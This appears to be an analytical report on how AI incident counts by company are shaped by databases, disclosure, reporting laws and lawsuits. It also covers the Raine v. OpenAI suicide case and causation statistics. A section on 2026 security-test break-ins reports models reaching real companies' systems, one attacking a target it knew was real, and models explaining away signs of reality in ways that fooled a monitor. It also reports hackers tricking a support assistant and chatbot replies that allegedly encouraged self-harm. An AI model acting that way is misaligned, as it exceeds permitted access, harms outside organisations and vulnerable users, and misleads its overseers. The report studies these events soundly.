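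Databases can disagree about roles even when the facts are clear. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The AIID lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, and it includes the hackers because they intentionally used the system. Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta, because they follow the EU's AI Act, which defines a deployer as a person or organization using an AI system "under its authority".

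They also had two language models independently label a sample of the same incidents, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across three runs, kappa was between 0.86 and 0.92 for providers and between 0.66 and 0.84 for deployers. A ranking by deployer therefore depends more on which person or model labels the incidents than a ranking by provider does.

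Another choice is whether to count the company that supplies a component. Allmendinger and colleagues normally count the maker of a product but not the maker of the model inside it. By that rule, the PocketOS incident would count under Cursor's maker but not under Anthropic.

Including the makers of components added only 53 incidents to the original 1,901. But the sample covered only companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and left out private companies such as OpenAI. Including component makers could matter much more for a company whose models mostly reach people through other firms' products.

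One incident can involve several developers. A 2020 study found that speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones. The study was recorded as a single incident, but a table that counts it once for each company would add five to its total. Allmendinger and colleagues avoid this by dividing each incident equally among the responsible companies when they report results by company.

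### What counts as one incident

The number of people harmed also varies enormously between entries. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. This counts as one incident, as do the suicide of a single chatbot user and the OECD's entry on Grok, which covers about 3 million sexualised images.

Counting every image separately would make the totals useless for most purposes, and the AIID's guide tells editors not to. It allows two entries for overlapping events, one for a whole campaign and one for a single attack within it, if each is useful on its own. The same harm can therefore be counted twice in one database.

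Mengesha and colleagues tried counting harms instead of entries. For 2025, they used a language model to estimate that 12 AIID entries about chatbots and self-harm represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these cases came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. The case total therefore depends almost entirely on two rough estimates, though a count of entries would give each of those two entries the same weight as an entry about one person's death.

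### Merging three databases

The same event can appear in all three databases, so adding up their totals would count it three times. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the databases as they stood in early September 2026:

1. They joined records that cited the same article or the same AIID entry.
2. A language model screened the OECD events that neither of the other databases covered, and kept those in which harm had occurred and AI had contributed.
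3. Software grouped records that had similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other.
4. A language model divided each group into separate incidents.
5. For possible duplicates among the AIID and AIAAIC entries, a model compared the two records directly. If it judged them to be the same, two more runs checked the decision without seeing the first verdict, and the majority decided.

This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 were only in the OECD's monitor. About two thirds of the total therefore depends on automated news monitoring and a language model's judgement that an incident took place.

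The model had instructions to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, while failing to merge them leaves a duplicate. The total therefore probably contains some duplicates. Among records that gave both dates, the median gap between the start of the harm and the date listed in the database was 117 days. Two databases could easily date the same event more than 45 days apart, in which case the software would not group the records by wording and date. The direct comparison could still match an AIID entry with an AIAAIC one, but duplicates involving the OECD's monitor were more likely to remain. Companies that stay in the news for months are probably the most likely to have such duplicates.

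### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Merging can remove duplicates, but it can't add harms that no database recorded. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate their six filters with examples of harms that are likely and unlikely to get an entry. One of their likely examples is a fatal crash of a driverless car that a regulator investigates. One of their unlikely ones is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. The two might fare like this:

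| Filter | Fatal driverless crash | Biased credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: can anyone see the harm? | The death is obvious | Each applicant sees only a refusal |
| Attribution: does anyone recognise AI's part? | There is no driver, so people suspect the software | Applicants may not know that a model scored them |
| Recording: does a record survive? | Police and the regulator write reports | The lender replaces the model without examining the pattern |
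| Disclosure: does the record reach someone who reports it? | The investigation attracts journalists | No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist hears of it |
| Capture: does the database pick up the report? | Many outlets cover the crash in English | There is no report to pick up |
| Scope: does it fit the database's definition? | A death in a specific event clearly fits | A statistical pattern without identifiable cases may count only as an issue |

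The credit-scoring model may have harmed far more people than the crash, but failing any one filter keeps it out of the database. Some harms fall between these extremes. For example, bias revealed by a lawsuit may eventually get an entry because the court has created a public record.

Small advantages at each filter compound into a large one. Suppose harms involving a famous company have a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and those involving an obscure company have a 70% chance. About 53% of the famous company's harms would reach the database (0.9⁶), compared with 12% of the obscure company's (0.7⁶). If both caused the same number of harms, the famous company would have about 4.5 times as many entries.

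The real advantage is unknown, but there are good reasons to expect one. Atherton and McGregor think that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting are probably overrepresented in the AIID. A journalist has more reason to write about a mistake by Google than about the same mistake by a little-known firm, and a volunteer is then more likely to find the article. Companies do little to fill the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with SEC filings and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

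Atherton and McGregor warn against presenting the AIID's counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias. They add that a high count may reflect a company's wide range of products or how editors once used tags.

### A register of invented citations

A specialised register can reduce some of these losses by covering one kind of source closely. *AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by the lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions from around the world about filings that contain material invented by AI, typically citations of cases that don't exist. It includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, apart from some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits invented citations that nobody noticed or that a court didn't discuss.

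The register had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the register had 2,203 by 19 October, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the cases, somebody had cited a real source for a claim it didn't support.

Charlotin's list covers only one kind of error, but in spring 2026 it was about as long as the whole AIID. Under the AIID's rules, an invented citation counts as an incident once it appears in a court filing, so most of Charlotin's cases should qualify. Adding all the missing cases could have nearly doubled the AIID. The number of legal incidents in the AIID depends heavily on which cases contributors chose to submit.

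Even when a court's decision is available, the tool is usually unknown. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 cases from the register, up to October 2025, in which US lawyers were responsible. The tool was identified in only 34 (30%). ChatGPT was involved in 18 of the 34, tools from the legal research service Westlaw in six, and Claude in five.

The share appears to have fallen since. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 entries for US lawyers in the register's downloadable file on 12 October 2026. Only 117 (20%) named a tool, while 321 were marked "Implied" and 145 "Unidentified". About 57 of the 117 mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 14 mentioned Claude. Vaquill has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the count.

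ChatGPT therefore accounts for about half of the named tools in both counts. Its share of all cases could be anywhere from 10%, if it was involved in none of the cases without a named tool, to 90%, if it was involved in all of them. The named cases also may not be typical, because a lawyer who typed a question into ChatGPT knows which tool to name to the judge, while one whose writing software has AI built in may not realise that it changed a citation. At least some lawyers did identify such software, since Pfefferkorn's list includes the writing assistants Grammarly and ProWritingAid.

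A named tool also isn't always the one that produced the error. In Fletcher v. Experian, which a US appeals court decided in February 2026, the lawyer named the legal research services Casetext and vLex among her sources. According to Vaquill, the court fined her $2,500 but did not determine which source produced the errors.

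## Why do developers that look for incidents and report them have more on record?

Many AI providers keep records of what users asked and what the software replied, so a lawyer who can't tell which tool invented a citation could sometimes find out from them. For some harms, those records are the only sign that AI was involved. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the victims see ordinary emails. The provider can see the account, the requests and the drafts, but it has to look for the case and publish it before anyone else hears about it.

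For a harm like this, the capture probability is the chance that the provider finds it multiplied by the chance that the provider then discloses it. Suppose two providers each have 100 such cases. The first finds half of them and publishes everything it finds, while the second finds a tenth and publishes a fifth of those. The record will show 50 cases for the first provider and 2 for the second.

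### What an outside investigator would need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the evidence that would explain an incident involving an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. They want three kinds:

- Activity logs, which record everything that went into the agent and came out of it. These include the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, any web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions.
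- System details, such as the exact version of the model and of the software around it, the settings and a log of recent changes. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the model so that they can rerun the events.
- Tool information, which covers what tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do, how it got access to them, what it tried and what errors came back.

Incident databases have almost none of this. Ezell and colleagues mention an entry that attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". With the developer's records, an investigator might have found a more precise cause, such as poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training. In the PocketOS case, nobody would have had to rely on the chatbot's own explanation if full logs had been available.

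Developers have most of this evidence, but Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share what they learn from it. The evidence also doesn't last, so someone who discovers a harm six months later may find the log gone. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely.

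### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026 several developers learned that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that had them hack fictional targets. The models ran without the safeguards used in public products. The incidents were similar, but they became public in very different ways.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. It knew that AI models were responsible but not which ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had the records that could identify them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that a security alert on 19 July led staff to suspicious activity on the company's own network. They connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. One of its teams had noticed an agent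 using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how serious it was.

OpenAI kept investigating and soon found more affected organisations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published an independent report the same day.

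OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began searching on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Claude's instructions ruled out internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

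Irregular notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to its spokesperson in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Anthropic's search probably led to those notices, because Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before the search. OpenAI also turned out to have had incidents in Irregular's tests.

Meta confirmed an incident around 5 August, after the news site The Information had reported it, according to a Reuters story in Shepparton News. Huo (2026) called the company's statement "very brief and vague" in NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

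Google waited longest. It learned at the end of July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had contacted it, though it had contacted the affected companies itself. According to Willison (2026), Google told the newspaper that the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped as soon as it identified a target as real.

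Anthropic's total, meanwhile, had grown because the company kept looking. In August, while gathering records for an independent review by METR, staff found some that the first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then extended the search far beyond its security tests, to about 481 million records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic published the result on 9 September.

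The extra work also made the incidents look worse. In July, Anthropic had described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in how its models behave, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran the models from midway through the tests, changed the evidence they were shown, and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Nobody outside the company could have corrected the July account without the logs and access to the models.

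### What a count by company means here

As of 17 September, Anthropic had confirmed four break-ins from Irregular's tests, Meta one and Google none. Google confirmed three the next day, after a newspaper had asked about them. Those break-ins were four months old, so the higher count didn't mean that Gemini had become more dangerous.

Google's reason for not reporting the three events also shows that incident counts depend on the threshold for reporting. If an incident requires harm, the developer has to decide whether entering a company's system without permission is harmful even when the intruder stops at once. Google decided that it wasn't. A company with a lower threshold would have reported the events and had three more incidents on record.

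The total also depends on what is counted. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, because four separate runs attacked the same company and were counted as one incident. Anthropic's total also leaves out a case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests, in which it was supposed to have internet access. A count by model would include that case under Claude.

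The OECD's monitor has two entries for what appears to be Meta's single incident. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records changes to another company's systems, but *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage.

Irregular, by contrast, regards the break-ins in its tests as a single issue that affected all four developers. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the break-ins are therefore about managing suppliers rather than the models' capabilities. Counting by cause would give one failure, due largely to the test setup.

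The open connection explains how the models got online, but not what they did next. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. An unreleased Claude model stopped when it realised that its target was real, and Gemini reportedly did the same each time. This could be an important difference between models, but there were too few runs to establish it. When Anthropic reran the unreleased model from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

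A fair comparison would start with the number of test runs. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Comparing Gemini with Claude would require knowing how many of Gemini's runs had the same open connection, and Google would have to search them as thoroughly. Even then, the result would apply to models that were instructed to hack and lacked their usual safeguards, not to ordinary use.

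A low count also tells us less when the developer has searched less. A company with no incidents on record may have had none, or may never have looked. Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million records, which is good evidence that such break-ins were rare in its data, though a search can miss some. When Anthropic tested a new automated monitor on its three original incidents, the monitor missed the one that worried the company most, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The monitor had accepted the model's written claim that everything around it was simulated.

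### Reports on misuse

Developers also publish reports about people who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) came from a team that investigates such cases full time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on data from Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's security firm, which helps organisations that have been hacked. OpenAI publishes similar reports.

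Investigators can tie a case to a model by starting from the account or from the attack. A provider that notices suspicious requests can follow the account's activity and see which of its models was used. Investigators who start from the attack have to work from whatever the attacker left behind, which may show that AI was involved without identifying the model. In May 2026, for example, Google found attack code that it believed somebody had developed with AI. *Google detects AI-assisted cyber exploit before mass attack* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Google did not think Gemini was used, which made Google's models unlikely but didn't show whose model it was. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a later case, in which Mandiant traced the theft of thousands of login credentials to an attacker whose equipment included "an AI coding chatbot".

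An investigation that starts from a provider's account always leads to that provider's own model, so a company that hires more investigators will mostly add cases under its own name. If it doubled the team and found twice as many cases, its models would seem twice as popular with criminals as before, even if the amount of misuse hadn't changed.

Outsiders can seldom check these reports. The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic's espionage report had none of the technical data that others would need to investigate. It also questioned why Chinese attackers would use Claude when they had plenty of Chinese models to choose from. Most of them may not use Claude, but Anthropic would see only those who do, so its report can't show which models attackers prefer.

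Companies also have a commercial reason to publish. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's reports as self-assessments that cast the company as both victim and hero. This is a reason for caution about a company's framing, though a company seems unlikely to invent misuse of its own product.

Models that people run on their own computers are almost entirely missing from these reports. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use it without an account, so its developer has no logs to search. Police might find the model on a suspect's computer, but no provider will discover the case on its own. If Anthropic bans a fraudster who then switches to a downloaded model, the fraud continues but Anthropic can no longer see it.

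A developer that searches for harmful material can have more reports on record even if its models produced none of that material. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material in 2025, and the vast majority came from Amazon, as Bloomberg reported in January 2026. Amazon had found the material by scanning data it had collected to train its models, so the reports concern images that were already in circulation, not images that its AI had made. A company that collected similar data and never scanned it would have had nothing to report. The total is therefore a very misleading measure of AI-generated abuse, and using it that way would put the blame on Amazon for material it found by checking its data.

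### What companies have to report

Companies probably disclose more incidents than Allmendinger and colleagues found in SEC filings (fewer than 2% of their sample). Those filings have to cover what matters to investors, which may not include harm to other people, and a blog post like Anthropic's wouldn't have counted.

Some laws now require companies to report incidents to the authorities. Mengesha and colleagues describe the main ones, as of May 2026:

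| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
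| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | The state government |

None of these laws requires the reports to be public. In the EU, the reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different bodies, which don't have to combine them. The authorities may therefore learn a lot about particular companies while the public databases stay unchanged. The duty for high-risk systems will take longer to have any effect, because a July 2026 amendment postponed the EU's rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported.

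Most AI systems fall outside all four rules. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. In an August letter to Meta about its break-in, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on testing advanced models, including a duty to disclose.

A duty to report would have required Google to disclose its three incidents, provided that the definition covered them, but it would not have made anyone search the test records. A company can report only what it knows about, so a reporting duty alone could even favour companies that don't look. The EU comes closer to requiring a search. Article 72 of the AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models oblige providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. But neither specifies how to analyse the data, so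 two companies could comply and still find very different shares of their incidents.

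## When a known chatbot is blamed for a death, how is its part judged?

When a family sues a chatbot company over a suicide, the two sides usually agree on which product the person used, because the conversations survive, but they disagree about how those conversations affected the person. A court has to decide whether the person would have died anyway and, if several things contributed, how much responsibility belongs to the chatbot's maker, neither of which can be determined from a count of such deaths.

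### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, at first mainly for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, the first such case against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC cite the chat logs and say that by late autumn 2024 Adam was telling ChatGPT about anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT later gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see warning signs, and offered to draft a farewell note. It also alleges that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that his messages about self-harm increased tenfold.

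The plaintiffs infer that ChatGPT's design caused the death. They argue that its memory of personal details, its human-sounding warmth and its habit of agreeing with users kept Adam talking and drew him away from people who could have helped. They also blame two changes in OpenAI's rules. They say that in May 2024 OpenAI stopped telling the model to refuse outright to discuss self-harm, and instead told it to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead.

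OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows the death was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described being ignored when he asked people around him for help. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI even blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use.

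Both sides cite numbers from the same logs, but these numbers are less informative than they look. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, by a group that advised the plaintiffs' lawyers, says ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more than Adam did. But chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users, and the count includes replies that recommend a suicide prevention line as well as harmful ones. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals could instead make ChatGPT look safer than it was. Adam had thousands of chats, so most replies contained no referral, and a referral does little good if the next reply continues the dangerous subject. A reader would need to see what ChatGPT wrote after each referral and what Adam did next.

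Outsiders have had to rely mostly on extracts from the chats. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family wanted only a selected part to stay sealed and that the court would decide.

### Where the lawsuits stand

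No verdict has settled the dispute. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the cases that one San Francisco court now handles together. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman had 12 of these cases at first and 33 by 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, reports that the families are still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

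One dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules for defective products. If the court decides it is a product, the families can pursue some claims without proving that OpenAI was careless. They would still have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT caused the harm.

Not all of the 33 lawsuits concern a death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that only five of the eight cases in the original request did. The people who died were aged 16 to 48. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that other plaintiffs say ChatGPT harmed them psychologically, for example by reinforcing delusions.

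The number of lawsuits also depends on when lawyers file them. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who coordinated their suits and reused long passages of text. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state could probably win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory would not settle whether ChatGPT caused the death in Raine.

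Garcia v. Character Technologies went further than Raine before it ended. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output.

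Google remained in the case even though Character.AI wasn't its product. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, the judge found that she had sufficiently alleged that Google gave the service significant help and knew about the dangers. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would justify a lawsuit. Conway therefore didn't decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the death, and nobody else will in this case, because court filings in January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google.

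### Could it, and did it?

Lawyers separate the question of whether conversations of this kind can raise the risk of suicide (general causation) from whether they did so for this person (specific causation). In a drug lawsuit, studies of many patients usually address the general question, and the plaintiff's medical history addresses the specific one.

The records of individual chatbot cases are often very detailed, but studying whole populations is difficult. The provider has the conversations, but when a user dies it may see only that the account is inactive. Death registers record suicides but not the conversations. Researchers would have to link the two sets of records, with strong privacy protections, to compare suicide rates among users with different experiences of the chatbot.

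The answer to the general question can help with the specific one. Suppose that among 10,000 people with similar histories, 10 would have died by suicide in a year without a chatbot, and 15 died when they had one. The relative risk is 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5. If the chatbot prevented no deaths, the share of the 15 that it caused is:

(relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3

Without other evidence, the chance that the chatbot caused a particular death in this group would therefore be one in three. Civil courts usually ask whether causation is more likely than not, so the statistics would be enough by themselves only if the relative risk were above 2. The probability for a particular person could be much higher if their chat log showed that the chatbot talked them out of seeking help, and would be lower if the log contained only homework questions.

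An average can also hide harm. If a chatbot prevented four of the 10 expected deaths and caused four others, the total would still be 10. A study of the whole group would show no effect, even though four people had died because of the chatbot. Evidence that chatbots are harmless or even helpful on average would therefore not defeat a family's strong individual case.

### "But for" and contribution

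Courts ask much the same "but for" question as the AIID's editors, and a death can have several "but for" causes. California juries usually consider whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct doesn't have to be the only or main cause, but it normally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore don't rule out ChatGPT as a cause of his death. They make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they could also have made him more vulnerable to what it wrote.

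The answer also depends on which alternative ChatGPT is compared with. If Adam had never had a chatbot, he might have confided in a person, or in nobody. If ChatGPT had kept the refusal rule that the complaint describes, he might have stopped raising the subject, turned to another website, or spoken to his family. The plaintiffs' design argument requires comparing ChatGPT with a safer version, and it could succeed even if ordinary use did him good. OpenAI's point about his earlier history mostly concerns what would have happened without a chatbot.

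### What evidence would help

Timing can rule out some causes. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users far more, and withdrew the update within days. Adam had died two weeks before its release, so the update can't have affected him.

Timing is less useful for explaining why Adam's use increased. The complaint places most of the increase after the February 2025 rule change, which fits the plaintiffs' theory but would also fit if Adam turned to ChatGPT more often because his condition was getting worse. The rule-change dates come from new editions of OpenAI's published description of how it wants its models to behave, and a new edition doesn't show that the model changed on the same day.

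OpenAI could test the plaintiffs' theory with its own data. If a change in the model drove the increase, other users who had talked about self-harm should also have started sending more messages soon after the change. If only Adam's use rose, his circumstances are a better explanation. Companies often release a new version to some users before others. If OpenAI did so here, comparing the two groups would be a stronger test because they would otherwise be similar.

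Evidence about a person's earlier life should come from outside the chats as well. OpenAI's account of Adam's history relies on what he told ChatGPT. Medical and school records, messages to friends and the memories of people who knew him could show whether he was getting better or worse before September 2024, and whether he withdrew from people before or after he began to confide in ChatGPT.

The whole exchange matters more than any single reply. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a test that sends one worrying message to a fresh chat could make the product look safer than it was for someone who had been talking to it for months. Picking the ten worst replies from thousands of chats can make it look more dangerous than it usually was. An investigator should read the chats in order and have several clinicians judge them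 independently, ideally without knowing which user later died, because that knowledge makes it tempting to see every ambiguous reply as a cause.

### How many deaths would happen anyway?

ChatGPT has so many users that a large number of them would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives the number of weekly users as more than 900 million. The US suicide rate has recently been about 14 per 100,000 people a year, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. At that rate, the expected number of deaths is:

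900,000,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 126,000 a year

Most users live outside the United States. The World Health Organization estimates the worldwide suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000, which would give 81,000 suicides a year among users, or more than 200 a day. The true figure depends on users' ages and countries, but by either calculation, tens of thousands of people a year would use ChatGPT in the weeks before a suicide that it did nothing to cause.

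Many would also have talked to it about suicide. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and the estimate could change as its methods improved. If the share was the same in February 2026, the number had grown to about 1.35 million.

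Suppose people in this group of 1.2 million die by suicide at a rate of 1% a year, about 70 times the US average. Around 230 would then die within a week of such a conversation, again without any effect from ChatGPT. Many families would therefore find a conversation about suicide from the person's last days even if the chatbot were harmless. Whether that conversation is evidence against the chatbot depends on what the chatbot said in its replies.

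OpenAI's estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal. In US government surveys, 1% to 2% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. A weekly share of 0.15% could mean 0.15% of users over a year, if the same people return every week, or as many as 7.8%, if they are different people each week. ChatGPT's users could therefore be at lower risk than other people, at higher risk, or about the same. Even if their share were clearly higher, the reason could be that people in distress seek out the chatbot.

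These expected numbers don't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If it raised or lowered users' risk by just 1%, there would be 810 more or fewer deaths a year than the expected 81,000. Nobody could see that difference in the total, because using the US rate instead of the worldwide rate changes the expected number by 45,000. To detect such an effect, researchers would need the actual number of deaths among users, which nobody has, and an expected number accurate to well within 1%.

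The small number of deaths in the lawsuits, compared with 81,000, is not reassuring, because a death leads to a lawsuit only if someone can open the chats, suspects that they mattered and finds a lawyer. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family heard nothing for three months while the security forces examined his devices, and only later came into contact with American lawyers. Other families may never look at the conversations.

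Counting a different outcome would avoid part of the problem. In their study of trends, Mengesha and colleagues chose to count conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or fails to discourage them. A reader can judge that from the text without knowing whether the person later died, or why.

### Which ChatGPT was it?

Even when everyone agrees that the product was ChatGPT, a person may have talked to several models. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes the first coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o. Mathias Habib's case belongs to the same group, but he began using ChatGPT in 2023, before GPT-4o existed. According to the lawsuit, he first expressed suicidal thoughts in late March 2026. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, so a later model must have generated the replies in his last weeks.

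The model's name isn't precise enough either, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times without renaming it. Adam Raine used it for about seven months. If one update made the replies more dangerous, a table that listed his death under "GPT-4o" would also count it against the earlier versions.

One model can also affect what another writes. A chatbot rereads the earlier part of a conversation before each reply, so a new model that takes over halfway reads the old model's replies and may continue in the same tone. ChatGPT's memory can similarly carry personal details from one conversation into the next. Since September 2025, ChatGPT has been able to switch to a different model for a single reply when a conversation becomes sensitive. A dangerous exchange might therefore begin with one model and end with another, and blaming only the model that wrote the last reply could miss where the trouble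 started.

To separate their effects, researchers would need the kind of logs and version details that Ezell and colleagues list, including whatever the memory feature had added. They could then give each version the same conversation and see which was more likely to produce a harmful reply at that point. They couldn't tell from rerunning the model whether a better reply would have saved the person's life.

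## How much use, and what kind of use, stands behind each system's count?

To compare coding tools fairly, an analyst has to know how much people use each one, but the available measures of market share disagree. Outsiders can count commits and pull requests in public projects. Vendors can also count users and the tokens their models process.

*Agent or Human?* found 141,034 commits signed by Claude Code and 27,179 by Copilot's cloud agent between June 2025 and August 2026, a ratio of 5.2 to 1. It identified Copilot's commits by the agent's own account, so it missed code people wrote with Copilot in their editors. It left out OpenAI's Codex because its rules couldn't identify Codex's commits.

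*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different ratio. The study searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026, accepted several kinds of signature and counted all versions of Copilot together. It found 138,249 commits for Claude and 118,012 for Copilot, or 1.2 to 1. In the same data, Copilot's signature appears in almost twice as many repositories as Claude's (4,487 against 2,434).

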